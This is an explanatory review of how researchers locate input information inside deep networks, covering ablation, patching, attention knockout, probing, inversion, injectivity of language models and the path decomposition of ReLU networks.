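# Where information about the input is stored in deep networks: evidence from ablation and fixing experiments

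## What layers do, and how an experiment removes, fixes or bypasses the input

A deep neural network is a chain of simple computations, called layers, that turns an input such as a photograph or a sentence into an output such as a label or the next word. Most introductions explain its success by saying that early layers detect simple features of the input and later layers combine these into more abstract ones. This explanation has an implication for where a network keeps information about its input. If each layer works only on the output of the layer before it, that information has to pass through every layer in turn. Researchers can test this by removing the input from part of a network, holding it constant, or letting it bypass some of the layers, and then measuring what the network can still do.

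### Layers and residual connections

A layer takes in a vector, an ordered list of numbers, and produces another. It multiplies the incoming vector by a matrix of weights, giving each unit a weighted sum z, and then applies a nonlinear function to each sum. LeCun, Bengio and Hinton (2015), in a review for *Nature*, name the most popular such function as the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, f(z) = max(0, z). A unit with weights 2 and −1 that receives the numbers 3 and 1 gets a sum of 5 and passes on 5. If the numbers are swapped, the sum is −1 and the unit passes on 0. So for any given input, a ReLU unit is either on or off. Depth would be pointless without the nonlinearity because, as Bengio, Courville and Vincent (2012) point out in *Representation Learning*, a stack of purely linear operations amounts to a single linear operation.

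A layer's output vector is the network's hidden state at that layer. In image networks, many layers are convolutional, which means that each unit receives input from only a small patch of the layer below and that the layer applies the same weights to every patch. Training sets the weights by running the network on many examples and repeatedly shifting each weight a little in the direction that lowers the error.

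In a plain stack the hidden state is all that the next layer gets, and whatever one layer discards is lost to every layer above. A residual connection changes this by adding the layer's input to its output:

h_next = h + f(h)

Here h is the hidden state that enters the layer and f is the layer's computation. The layer now corrects the state instead of replacing it, and where f(h) is zero the state passes through unchanged. A signal can go through or around each computation, so three such layers give it eight possible routes (2 × 2 × 2), one of which avoids all three computations. A late layer can therefore receive something close to the raw input, and we can no longer tell from the order of the layers which computations the information has passed through.

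### Transformers as a grid

Most language models today are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector called its embedding. It then carries a separate hidden state for each token through the layers. These hidden states form a grid, with token positions along the bottom and layers up the side. Vision-language models add columns for pieces of an image.

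Each layer has an attention part and a part known as the MLP, a small network of ordinary layers. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, write the layer as follows, with Norm standing for a step that rescales the state:

a = Attention(Norm(h))

m = MLP(Norm(h + a))

h_next = h + a + m

The MLP works on each position separately. In attention, every position produces a query vector, a key vector and a value vector. To update one position, the model takes the dot product of its query with its own key and the keys of all earlier positions. The softmax function converts these scores into weights that add up to one, and the position receives the weighted sum of the values. Each layer runs several copies of this mechanism, called attention heads, in parallel. Attention is the only part of a transformer that moves information from one position to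 another, and the experiments in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023) rely on that fact. A transformer with no layers has no attention, so it can only guess the next token from the current one, such as "Obama" after "Barack", an example from *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021).

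Elhage and colleagues also gave the running total h its usual name, the residual stream. At any layer, it is the original embedding plus everything that the layers below have added. Layers communicate by reading from this sum and adding to it. What one layer adds stays there until a later layer cancels it by adding the negative, and Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some units and heads do this.

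### Two versions of the feature hierarchy

LeCun and colleagues give the standard account of how layers process images. The first layer detects edges at particular places and angles, the second detects arrangements of edges, the third assembles these into parts of familiar objects, and later layers detect whole objects as combinations of parts. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) describes much the same sequence, from edges and textures to eyes and blades of grass, and then to dogs and frisbees. Bengio and colleagues offered theoretical reasons to expect such a hierarchy. Many later features can use the same intermediate feature, so the number of ways to reuse parts can grow exponentially with depth, and for some families of functions a deep network is exponentially more efficient than a shallow one. Abstract concepts can also often be built from less abstract ones. But Bengio and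 colleagues claim only that deep architectures "can potentially lead" to more abstract features at higher layers.

The feature-hierarchy view combines two claims. The strong claim is that each layer needs the features computed by the layer before it, so a break anywhere in the chain leaves the later layers with nothing to work on. The weak claim is only that later layers are on average more abstract than earlier ones, which leaves open whether any particular layer depends on the one before it.

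If deleting layer 15 of a 30-layer network hardly affects its performance, that is evidence against the strong form of the hierarchy claim, in which each layer builds on the features of the one before. It is not evidence against the weak form, in which later features are more abstract than earlier ones. A residual connection delivers the features of layer 14 straight to layer 16, and those features may still be less abstract than the ones at layer 25. Visualisations and probes, the main evidence for a hierarchy, bear mostly on the weak form. Lakshminarayanan, Singh and Rajkumar (2022) tested the strong form in *Explicitising the Implicit Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks via Duality*. They linked two networks, showed the image to only one of them, and fed the other a constant, reasoning that a hierarchy without the image should have nothing to build from. Csordás and colleagues also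 examine the strong form, asking whether deep language models compose features into new, higher-order computations or merely spread the same kinds of computation over more layers.

### Interfering with "What is the capital of Italy?"

*Attend First, Consolidate Later* (Ben-Artzy and Schwartz, 2024) puts this question to language models, along with 193 others of the same form. The model produces its answer at the last position of the prompt, but "Italy" is in an earlier column of the grid. To answer "Rome", the model has to move information about Italy to the last position, and only attention can do this.

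The word "Rome" does not appear in the question. The model learned the link between Italy and Rome during training and stores it in the weights, which are the same for every prompt. The information that this prompt concerns Italy and not France exists only in the hidden states, which the model computes afresh each time. Locating the input information is therefore a separate problem from locating the fact, although the hidden states can contain both. Geva and colleagues found that early MLPs add attributes recalled from the weights to the hidden state at the subject of a sentence, so the state in the "Italy" column may come to hold much more than the country's name.

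**Ablation** removes a component or its content. The term comes from neuroscience, where researchers damage tissue in a controlled way and observe which abilities are impaired. In *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks*, Meyes, Lu and colleagues (2019) applied this method to a small classifier of handwritten digits by setting all the incoming weights of one unit to zero. The intact network's accuracy was 94.6%. Removing one of the 20 units in the first hidden layer lowered it by 44.5 percentage points, and removing another lowered it by 1.4.

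In the Italy example, the experimenter overwrites the hidden state in the "Italy" column at, say, layer 20 and looks at whether the model still answers "Rome". Because that state is a running total, overwriting it wipes out what all the earlier layers wrote there, whereas ablating the output of a single layer removes only one term of the sum. Something has to go in the empty place, and there are several candidates:

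- Zeros are the simplest. But *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) cautions that zero is an arbitrary value for a model, with no special claim to be neutral.
- A mean state, averaged over many inputs, deletes only what varies among those inputs and keeps what they share, as *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) explains. An average over 194 questions about capitals would lose the identity of the country and keep the fact that some country stands in that place.
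- Random replacement puts in noise. Ben-Artzy and Schwartz either drew a random vector and scaled it to the length of the original, or shuffled the entries of the original state.
- Resampling inserts a state from some other input. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) separates this from mean ablation: the mean inserts one average state, while resampling inserts many real ones in turn and averages their effects.

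The choice can alter the result, as *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) notes in reviewing earlier work.

**Fixing** holds a signal at a set value. The value may be a constant, like the vector of ones that Lakshminarayanan and colleagues supplied in place of every image. It may also be the signal's own value at an earlier layer. Ben-Artzy and Schwartz took the hidden states of all tokens before the current one at some layer k and copied them into every layer above. If k is 16, the last position can still attend to "Italy" at layer 25, but the state there is the one from layer 16. A constant removes the information, whereas freezing at layer k keeps it and stops only its further processing. If the model still answers "Rome" when k is 16, it did not need layers 17 and up to process "Italy" further.

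**Bypassing** lets the signal pass around a layer. Csordás and colleagues skip layer s by setting the state after it equal to the state before it. In a network with residual connections, this is the same as ablating the layer's whole output with zeros, so identical experiments can look different because they go by different names. A narrower version skips only the attention part of every layer from k upward. From layer k on, the last position can receive no more information about Italy, but its MLPs can still process what has already arrived.

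**Patching** replaces a hidden state with the one computed at the same place for another input. For example, the experimenter runs "What is the capital of France?" and saves the states in the "France" column, then runs the same question about Italy and overwrites the "Italy" state at one layer with the saved one. If the model answers "Paris", the layers above still take the country from that column. If it answers "Rome", they no longer do, most plausibly because the last position already has the information needed for the answer. Patching is more precise than ablation because the new state also comes from a question about a country's capital, so only the country changes. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes the steps, and *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) lists causal mediation analysis, causal tracing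 and interchange interventions as other names for the method.

The direction of a patch also matters. Putting the "France" state into the Italy run tests whether the original state was necessary for "Rome", while putting the "Italy" state into the France run tests whether that state is sufficient to produce "Rome". Heimersheim and Nanda use a toy circuit to show that the two tests can give different results. If two places each hold the country and either one is enough, corrupting one changes nothing, and an experimenter who runs only that test will wrongly conclude that it plays no part. If the model needs both places, restoring one alone has no effect, so the second test misses them.

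**Attention knockout** leaves the hidden states alone and cuts the links between them. Geva and colleagues set the attention score between two chosen positions to minus infinity before the softmax, in all heads of a layer, which makes the corresponding weight zero. The softmax then spreads the lost weight over the remaining positions (*Cultural Binding Heads in Language Models*, 2026), so the last position attends more strongly to them. Geva and colleagues cut the links in a window of neighbouring layers (nine of the 48 in GPT-2, five of the 28 in GPT-J) and slid the window upward. They stress that the method finds where information travels, not where it is located. Because the method also changes the computation and not the input, *Deneb-Vritra* (2026) adds controls that cut other kinds of links in the same layers. Information can also take indirect routes. If the token after "Italy" already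 carries information about the country, the last position can get it from there, even when the link between "Italy" and the last position is cut.

### Decodable and used

A probe is a small classifier, or a simple regression for numerical properties, that researchers train to predict a property from a hidden state. If the probe succeeds, the property is decodable at that place, but the network uses the property only if it affects the network's output. A property can remain decodable after the network has stopped using it, because information stays in the residual stream until some layer cancels it. A probe may well find "Italy" in its column near the top of a model, long after the last layer that read it there.

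*Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (Sharma, Dawes and Raval, 2026) demonstrates the gap between what probes can decode and what a model uses. It studies very small transformers, with two layers of one head each, trained on strings of balanced brackets. To close a bracket correctly, the model has to find the most recent one still open. Probes could also recover the depth of nesting, and on harder versions of the task their estimates correlated with the true depth at about 0.67. Deleting the residual stream directions that encoded depth did not reduce accuracy. Cutting the single attention link from a closing bracket to its opener lowered accuracy on widely separated pairs by about 97 percentage points, compared with 1.4 for a randomly chosen link. However, further tests showed that the depth and distance directions help determine where attention goes.

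The arithmetic case of Darade and Thorat (2026), in *Represented Is Not Computed*, is cleaner. Their ten-layer transformers receive a number N, a base B and a digit position D, and have to report the digit of N at that position when written in base B. The formula is

digit = ⌊N / B^D⌋ mod B

where the brackets mean rounding down. For N = 255, B = 16 and D = 1 the answer is 15. The models got 99.83% of unseen combinations right. At the position that holds D, a linear probe recovered the quotient N / B^D almost perfectly by layer 2 (R² of 0.96, where 1 is perfect), which makes it tempting to say that the model works through the formula step by step. Darade and Thorat then patched the attention route from that position to the output, using states from prompts that differed in one quantity only. When the other prompt differed in N, or in B, every answer stayed as it was. When it differed in D,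 99.84% of answers switched to those of the other prompt. The quotient was there to be read, but along this route the output took only D. Probes could also recover the quotient fairly well from networks with the same architecture and no training whatever, so a successful probe need not reflect anything that the network has learned to do.

### Changing a trained network, or training a changed one

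Ben-Artzy and Schwartz change models that are already trained and do not train them further. This method shows what a particular network relies on after being trained without the change. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues instead train a network under the changed conditions, with a constant input, which shows what a network of that design can learn to do without.

Meyes and colleagues removed groups of filters, the units of a convolutional layer, from VGG-19, an image classifier with 19 layers of weights. Accuracy fell by amounts that varied greatly with the layer. When they resumed training, the damaged network regained most of the lost accuracy within one episode, even with up to 80% of the filters in one layer removed. The trained network had therefore been using filters that the task did not require. Conversely, if a network learns to classify images while part of it receives only a constant,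 this shows that the part can do its job without the image, but not whether the same part of an ordinarily trained network uses the image when it has it.

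## Evidence for a layer-by-layer hierarchy: visualisation, probes and inversion

The first evidence for a feature hierarchy came from visualising what individual units respond to. A unit in the first layer of an image network multiplies pixels by weights, so we can display its weights as a small image to see what it responds to. This doesn't work for a unit in layer 4, because its weights apply to the outputs of layer 3 instead of to pixels. *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (Zeiler and Fergus, 2013) presented a way to trace the activity of such units back to the image.

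### From edges to dogs

Their eight-layer network had learned to sort 1.3 million ImageNet photographs into 1,000 classes. To examine one activation, they set all the others in its layer to zero and ran the signal backwards through the layers below, using the same filters in transposed form. Max pooling is hard to reverse because it keeps only the largest value in each small region, so Zeiler and Fergus recorded the position of every maximum on the way up and put the values back in those positions on the way down. The resulting pattern of pixels shows which parts of the image produced the activation.

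Zeiler and Fergus made these reconstructions for the nine strongest activations of each feature they examined. Layer 2 responded to corners and to combinations of edges and colours, and layer 3 to textures such as mesh. Layer 4 responded to dog faces and birds' legs, and layer 5 to whole objects, such as keyboards and dogs in many poses. Some of the reconstructions corrected wrong guesses about what a feature responded to. For example, the images that most strongly activated one layer 5 feature seemed to have little in common until the reconstructions picked out the grass in the background. But the recorded positions used in each reconstruction come from one particular photograph, so the result is bound to resemble part of it, as Zeiler and Fergus acknowledge.

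They also measured the hierarchy by training a simple classifier on the output of each layer, using a different collection of photographs with 256 categories. Accuracy was 24.6% from layer 1, 51.3% from layer 4 and 71.7% from layer 7. On a similar collection with 101 categories, it levelled off after layer 5. Another of their results fits the strong form of the hierarchy less well. When they retrained a very similar network from scratch without layers 3 and 4, its ImageNet error rose only from 40.5% to 45.4%.

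### Linear probes

Classifiers of this kind became a standard instrument with Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*. Their probe takes a hidden state h, multiplies it by a matrix W, adds a vector b and turns the result into class probabilities:

softmax(Wh + b)

They trained a separate probe for each layer they examined, without changing the network. In ResNet-50, an image classifier with residual connections, the probe's error on ImageNet was 99% at the input, 94% after the first residual block, 76% after the seventh and 31% after the sixteenth and last. It rose only once, by one percentage point. The training objective rewards separable classes only at the last layer, so the steady improvement in earlier layers is a by-product.

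Some of that improvement may come from the later probes having more inputs. To keep the probes manageable, Alain and Bengio averaged each channel over the whole image, which gave the probe 256 numbers at the first block and 2,048 at the last. But the error also fell from 77% to 51% across six blocks that all had 1,024 channels, so the number of inputs cannot explain all of the improvement.

There is an apparent paradox here. If Y is computed from X alone, and Z from Y alone, a theorem known as the data processing inequality states that

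I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; Y)

where I is mutual information, the amount that one variable reveals about another. In a plain stack of layers, then, no layer can hold more information about the image than the layer below it. The probes nevertheless do better and better. Alain and Bengio explain this with a picture of a lion and a printout of raw file data for the same lion. The printout contains at least as much information, but only the picture would make anyone run. Probe accuracy measures how convenient the form of the information is, and a layer can improve the form while losing some of the content.

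Even layers with random weights can lower probe error to some extent. In a small classifier of handwritten digits, it fell from 8% to 2% across the layers before any training. A further experiment bears more directly on the strong form of the hierarchy claim. Alain and Bengio built a digit classifier of 128 layers, far too deep to train normally, and added a connection that carried the signal around the first half. The network then learned the task with low error, even though probes showed that the roughly 64 bypassed layers carried no useful signal.

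### Object information in single units

Probes combine all the features they receive, so they cannot show whether individual units become more abstract. In *Prune and distill*, Muratore, Tafazoli and colleagues (2022) measured both individual units and populations of units in VGG-16, an image classifier without residual connections. They sampled 250 units per layer, ran 1,500 ImageNet photographs through the network and computed the mutual information between each unit's activation and a property of the image patch that reaches it.

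Information about brightness was already low in the first layer of the trained network. Information about contrast peaked in the third convolutional layer, and information about edge orientation and corners peaked in the fifth. All of these then declined. Information about the object's category stayed low and flat for roughly half the network's depth, rose through the last convolutional layers, and then jumped in the fully connected layers, where each unit receives input from every unit in the layer below. The accuracy of linear classifiers that used the activity of 100 units to distinguish ten categories followed much the same curve. In the first half of the network, they did about as well on a copy with random weights as on the trained one.

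To test whether training causes the decline of simple features, Muratore and colleagues kept the trained weights up to a certain layer and left random weights above it. Contrast information kept growing through the random convolutional layers, so the later layers of the trained network had learned to suppress it. Orientation information fell even in the random layers, though less than in the trained ones, which suggests that part of its decline comes from the architecture.

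Simple features appear early and fade, and object categories emerge late, which is about as strong as the evidence for a hierarchy gets. However, the measurements are of individual units, so a property that has faded from them may survive in the layer's joint activity. The measurements also do not establish whether a late layer depends on the features immediately below it.

Theory also offers some support. Petrini (2023), in *Breaking the Curse of Dimensionality in Deep Neural Networks*, constructed artificial data in which high-level features consist of lower-level ones and each feature can take several interchangeable forms, like synonyms. Deep networks learned, layer by layer, to ignore which synonym had occurred, whereas shallow networks did not, and the amount of data they need grows much faster with input size. So deep networks can learn a hierarchy in stages when the data are built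 with one, though photographs and sentences may not closely resemble such data.

### Language models peak in the middle

In *Layer by Layer* (Skean, Arefin and colleagues, 2025), some intermediate layer did better than the last one on nearly all of 32 tasks in which a hidden state serves as a summary of a text, for example to classify it or group it with similar texts. The average gain was between 2% and 16%, and the best layer was often around the middle, so the representations did not simply improve with depth. The models included Llama 3 and Pythia, which predict the next token, and BERT, which fills in missing words using the text on both sides.

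They also measured how much each layer compresses a prompt. The method takes the hidden states of all the tokens, computes the matrix of their dot products and rescales its eigenvalues p_i to add up to one. The entropy is then

S = −Σ p_i log p_i

If the states all point in nearly the same direction, one eigenvalue dominates and S is close to zero. In Pythia, S dipped sharply in the middle layers, and the dip deepened during training. In BERT, S stayed high throughout.

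In four of the five image transformers that Skean and colleagues tested, accuracy rose all the way to the final layers, as the older work would predict. The fifth, AIM, learns by predicting the next patch of an image, and its accuracy peaked in the middle layers, as it did in the language models. Skean and colleagues conclude that next-item prediction causes the pattern. They may be right about the compression, but one image model is weak evidence, and BERT's best layer also came before its last even though BERT does not predict the next token.

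Something similar happens when a model picks up a task from examples in its prompt. After "a → b, b → c, c →" the right continuation is "d", while after "a → A, b → B, c →" it is "C". *From Compression to Expansion* (Jiang, Dong and colleagues, 2025) divided the variance of the hidden state at the final arrow among prompts for the same task by the squared distance between the averages for different tasks. A low ratio means that the state carries information about the task and little else. The ratio fell through the early layers to a minimum at an intermediate layer and then rose again, but it was flat across the layers of an untrained model.

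Jiang and colleagues supported this with an intervention. They copied the state from a given layer into a run without examples, and the model performed the task best when the state came from the layer with the lowest ratio. Answers read directly from the hidden state became accurate only above that layer. The most abstract description of the task therefore sits in the middle of these language models, and the upper layers represent particulars again, such as which letter to print. In earlier studies of image classifiers that they review, comparable ratios fall steadily with depth. The language model result is a problem even for the weak form of the hierarchy as a general rule about deep networks.

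### What happens to the dalmatian's spots

A classifier does not need the exact pattern of a dog's spots to label it a dalmatian, so it could discard the pattern as more abstract features form. Inversion tests this by trying to reconstruct the image from a hidden state. Mahendran and Vedaldi (2014), in *Understanding Deep Image Representations by Inverting Them*, searched for an image whose features match the given ones, with a penalty that favours natural-looking images. Reconstructions from the convolutional layers were photographically faithful but grew fuzzier with depth. Reconstructions from the fully connected layers were arrangements of parts similar, but not identical, to those in the original.

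Information that such a search fails to recover may still be present in the features. Dosovitskiy and Brox (2015), in *Inverting Visual Representations with Convolutional Networks*, trained a second network to predict the image from the features of AlexNet, an eight-layer classifier. This network recovered colours and rough positions even from the last layer, whereas the earlier method had lost them in the higher layers. Its reconstructions were blurry because a network trained in this way produces the average of all the images that could have given rise to the features.

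But this method can also add information that the layer does not hold. When Dosovitskiy and Brox computed hand-designed features from greyscale photographs, their network often coloured the grass and the sky correctly, although the features contained no colour. It had learned what grass usually looks like. A good reconstruction thus combines information from the layer with what the decoder has learned about images in general.

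Badger (2022), in *Depth and Representation in Vision Models*, also searched for a matching image, but used ResNet50 and started from random noise. The test photograph showed a dalmatian. The search recovered the exact spots from the first three of the network's five stages, but from the last two it recovered a dog with the outline of a head and different spots. The spots also disappeared at the fourth stage in an untrained copy of the network, so training to classify cannot be the only cause. A shortage of room does not explain the loss either, because the fourth stage outputs more than 369,000 numbers and the image consists of about 268,000.

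Badger attributes the loss to many different images having nearly the same hidden state. In untrained networks, the search could keep bringing the hidden state closer to its target while the image moved further from the original. A very small difference between two states could still encode the difference in spots, but in practice the search could not use it.

### A classifier that keeps everything

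Does a network have to lose detail in order to classify well? Jacobsen and colleagues (2018), in *i-RevNet*, answered this by designing a network that cannot lose any before its last step. Its layers follow the same scheme as some ciphers. In simplified form, a layer splits the hidden state into two halves, a and b, and computes

a_new = b

b_new = a + F(b)

where F can be any stack of convolutions, invertible or not. To undo the layer, one reads b off directly, computes F(b) again and subtracts it from b_new to get a. Ordinary networks also shrink the image as it moves upward, typically by pooling, which destroys information. i-RevNet instead rearranges the pixels into additional channels.

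Networks of this kind still generalise well on hard problems. The later paper *PIE* (2021) takes this result to mean that losing information is not necessary for learning good features. It qualifies this by noting that the network does not compress the data and is invertible only up to the last layer. i-RevNet shows only that one such design exists, so ResNet50 may still blur the spots, though it does not have to do so to recognise the dog. Ordinary classifiers tend to lose information about the input as they form features, but the two processes are separate.

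### Different prompts, different states

For language models there is now a theorem. A map is injective if two different inputs never give the same output. Many components of a transformer are not injective, and researchers often assumed that the whole model is not either. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, proved that it almost always is. Let r(s; θ) be the final hidden state at the last token of a prompt s, in a model with weights θ. After any finite number T of training steps, with probability one,

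s ≠ s′ implies r(s; θ_T) ≠ r(s′; θ_T)

for all prompts up to the model's maximum length. The theorem requires three things:

- Every component must be real-analytic, which means very smooth. GELU and tanh qualify, but the ReLU function has a kink at zero and does not.
- The starting weights must come from a continuous random distribution, such as a Gaussian.
- Training must proceed by gradient descent with step sizes between 0 and 1.

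The proof takes two different prompts and treats the squared distance between their final states as a function of the weights. This function is real-analytic, so it is either zero for all weights or zero only on a set of measure zero, which a random draw has probability zero of landing in. Finding one setting of the weights that separates the prompts rules out the first case. For example, if the prompts differ at an earlier token, one can set an attention head so that the last position attends almost entirely to that token. The states therefore differ at the start of training. They continue to differ during training because a step of gradient descent cannot map a region of weights with positive volume into the measure-zero set.

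One can build exceptions by hand, for example by giving two words exactly the same embedding. Nikolaou and colleagues looked for accidental ones in trained models. They compared the last-token states of every pair among 100,000 prompts, about five billion comparisons, and found no match in any model or layer. The threshold for a match was a distance of 0.000001. In Llama-3.1-8B, the closest pair was 0.001 apart at the first layer and 0.62 apart at the last.

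They also wrote an algorithm, SipIt, that recovers the prompt from the model's weights and the hidden states of all positions at one layer. The state at the first position depends only on the first token, so SipIt tries candidate tokens until one reproduces that state. It then keeps this token fixed and does the same for the second position, and so on to the end. For a prompt of T tokens, the number of trials is at most T times the vocabulary size, and usually far smaller because gradients guide the search. On 100 prompts of 20 tokens each, SipIt recovered every token from the hidden states of GPT-2 Small, in 28 seconds on average.

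The SipIt algorithm demonstrates a weaker result than the theorem. According to the theorem, the state at the last position alone identifies the entire prompt, but Nikolaou and colleagues leave an efficient method for recovering the prompt from that state to future work. SipIt only requires each column of the grid to identify its own token, whose embedding entered that column at the bottom.

This is compatible with the lost spots because text inputs are more restricted than images. *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) points out that language models are not strictly invertible. If arbitrary inputs are allowed, an input that reproduces a model's output may not resemble the original. The models are invertible only when the inputs are restricted, as real text is by its finite vocabulary. Two different prompts must differ by at least one whole token, whereas the difference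 between two photographs can be arbitrarily small.

### Recoverable is not the same as used

Nikolaou and colleagues conclude that when a probe fails on a language model, missing information is not the cause. That is correct under their conditions, but it makes the presence of information a weak finding, because the theorem holds even for a model with random weights, which cannot answer any question. The theorem also covers differences that should not change the answer. The final state for "What is the capital of Italy?" differs from the state for the same question with a typing error, though the model should answer "Rome" to both.

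Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, tested directly whether BERT uses a property by removing it from the hidden states. They trained a linear probe to predict the property, such as a word's part of speech, from the word's hidden state. The probe's weights W pick out the directions it relies on, and they removed these directions by projecting all the states onto the space where W gives zero. They then trained a new probe on what was left, removed its directions too, and repeated this until no linear probe did appreciably better than always guessing the most common label. Finally, they had BERT predict the word from the cleaned state.

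Removing hundreds of directions could do damage whatever they encode, so Elazar and colleagues also removed the same number of random directions as a control. The intact model predicted the word correctly about 94% of the time. (It had the word in its input, so this is an easy task.)

| Property removed | Probe accuracy before removal | Word accuracy after removal | Word accuracy after random removal |
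|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech, fine | 89.5% | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Part of speech, coarse | 92.3% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of named entity | 93.5% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 94.3% | 93.9% |

Probes could detect phrase boundaries quite well, but removing the boundary information did not harm the model's predictions. Removing coarse part-of-speech information lowered prediction accuracy by 32 points, compared with about 4 for removing random directions. Across the six properties, the rank correlation between probe accuracy and the effect of removal on predictions had a magnitude of only about 0.09, though six properties are too few to rule out a moderate correlation.

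The row for grammatical relations deserves more caution than Elazar and colleagues give it. They count this property among the important ones, but removing it took out 738 directions, and removing as many random directions was almost as destructive. When they repeated the experiment with the word hidden from BERT, both removals gave the same figure, 4.7%.

The evidence on parts of speech is stronger, partly because the errors are the kind one would expect if the model had lost this information. When the word was hidden and the coarse part of speech was removed, accuracy fell from 78% to 4% on conjunctions, but only from 43% to 34% on nouns. The model now produced words like "rotate", "say" and "final" in place of "and", "of" and "a". Elazar and colleagues then gave the correct part of speech back to the model as a separate input and retrained the final prediction step. Accuracy recovered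 fully, which suggests that the procedure had not destroyed much else that the task requires.

They then applied the removal at each layer in turn. When BERT had the word in its input, probes could decode its part of speech with over 80% accuracy at every layer, but removal hurt performance most at layer 11 of 12, where the drop was 41 points larger than with the random control. When the word was hidden, removal hurt most around layer 3 and at the last layer, although probes could decode the part of speech accurately only near the top. How easily a property could be decoded at a layer was therefore a poor guide to how much the model depended on it there.

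Removing a property at one layer did not always remove it from later layers, either. When Elazar and colleagues deleted the part of speech from one of the first seven layers, with the word in the input, probes on later layers recovered it with a loss of only 6 to 13 points. A linear method leaves nonlinear traces of a property, and later layers could apparently convert these into a form that a linear probe can detect.

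## Splitting a ReLU network into gates and weights

An image affects the output of a ReLU network by supplying the numbers that enter the first layer and by determining which units are on. Lakshminarayanan and Singh (2020), in *Neural Path Features and Neural Path Kernel*, wrote the output in a form that separates these two effects. They then trained pairs of networks in which one network sets the gates (the on or off states of the units) and the other computes the output. In their main experiment, the gates came from a trained image classifier, and weights trained from scratch on those gates came within one percentage point of an ordinary network's accuracy.

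### The output as a sum over paths

We can write the output of a ReLU unit, max(0, z), as z × G, where the gate G is 1 if z is positive and 0 otherwise. Once we know all the gates for a given input, only multiplication and addition remain, so we can multiply out the brackets in the expression for the network's output.

A path starts at one input number, passes through one unit in each hidden layer and ends at the output. Its activity A(x, p) is the product of the gates along it, which is 1 if every unit on the path is on and 0 if any is off. Its value v(p) is the product of the weights along it. If x(p) is the input number at which path p starts, the output is

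f(x) = Σ_p x(p) · A(x, p) · v(p)

The formula comes from expanding the output one layer at a time. The output is a sum over the units of the last hidden layer, where each term is an output weight times the unit's gate times its weighted sum. Each weighted sum is itself a sum over the units one layer down, with terms of the same form. Repeating this substitution down to the input leaves one product for each path. The formula is exact for networks without biases, the constants that many networks add to each weighted sum.

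One example is a small network with inputs x1 and x2, units a and b in the first hidden layer, and units c and d in the second. The weights into a are (1, −1) and those into b are (1, 1). The weights into c are (1, −1) and those into d are (−1, 1). The output is c + d.

For the input (2, 1), the sums at a and b are 1 and 3, so both units are on. The sum at c is 1 − 3 = −2, which turns c off, and the sum at d is −1 + 3 = 2. The output is 2. For the input (1, 2), the sum at a is −1, so a is off, while b again passes on 3. Unit c gets −3 and is off, d gets 3, and the output is 3. The eight paths give the same results:

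| Path | Value | Contribution for (2, 1) | Contribution for (1, 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1 → a → c | 1 | inactive | inactive |
| x2 → a → c | −1 | inactive | inactive |
| x1 → b → c | −1 | inactive | inactive |
| x2 → b → c | −1 | inactive | inactive |
| x1 → a → d | −1 | 2 × −1 = −2 | inactive |
| x2 → a → d | 1 | 1 × 1 = 1 | inactive |
| x1 → b → d | 1 | 2 × 1 = 2 | 1 × 1 = 1 |
| x2 → b → d | 1 | 1 × 1 = 1 | 2 × 1 = 2 |
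| Sum | | 2 | 3 |

The values depend only on the weights, so they are the same for both inputs. Only the input numbers and the set of active paths differ.

The gates alone do not determine the output. Doubling the input to (4, 2) doubles every weighted sum but leaves every gate unchanged, so the same four paths are active and the output doubles to 4. Lakshminarayanan and Singh (2020) use this in *Deep Gated Networks* to construct a dataset of two examples, an input x with label 1 and 2x with label −1, that no ReLU network without biases can learn.

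The path values do not determine the individual weights either. If we multiply the weights into b by 10 and divide the weights out of it by 10, every path value and every gate stays the same. *Path-conditioned training* (Lebeurrier, Vayer and Gribonval, 2026) uses this invariance in a method for rescaling ReLU networks.

The sum over paths is useful for analysis but impractical for running a network. With n input numbers, w units per hidden layer and L layers of weights, there are n × w^(L−1) paths to each output. One of the networks that Lakshminarayanan and Singh trained on handwritten digits has 784 inputs and four hidden layers of 128 units, which gives it about 150,000 weights but about 210 billion paths to each output. *Rank and computation of the pathlifting Jacobian of a DAG ReLU network* (2026) still describes computing all the path values as a problem for large networks, and recommends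 its own software for toy ones. The path values cannot vary independently, because each weight belongs to many paths.

In this form, layers depend on each other only through the gates. No path's contribution depends on that of any other path, which looks nothing like a feature hierarchy. But whether d is on depends on the outputs of a and b, so a network could still build abstract features layer by layer and use them to control which paths are active.

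### The neural path kernel

A kernel is a function that measures how similar two inputs are. Some learning methods need nothing else from the inputs: they predict the label of a new example from its similarities to the training examples. The path formula suggests a kernel of its own. List the products x(p) · A(x, p) for all paths as one long vector, do the same for a second input x′, and take the dot product:

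K(x, x′) = Σ_p x(p) · A(x, p) · x′(p) · A(x′, p)

This is the neural path kernel. A path contributes to it only if it is active for both inputs. In a fully connected network, every input number feeds every unit of the first layer, so equally many shared active paths start at each of them. We can therefore take that number outside the sum:

K(x, x′) = ⟨x, x′⟩ × overlap(x, x′)

Here ⟨x, x′⟩ is the dot product of the two inputs, and the overlap is the number of paths that start at any one input coordinate and are active for both inputs.

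The overlap has a simple form as well. To stay active for both inputs, a path must pass through a unit that is on for both in every hidden layer. If layer l has n_l such units, the path can use any of them, whatever it did in the other layers. The number of paths is therefore the product

overlap(x, x′) = n_1 × n_2 × … × n_(L−1)

and n_l is just the dot product of the two gate vectors at layer l. Lakshminarayanan and Singh (2021), in *Disentangling Deep Neural Networks with Rectified Linear Units Using Duality*, drew attention to this product form, which they had left in an appendix the year before.

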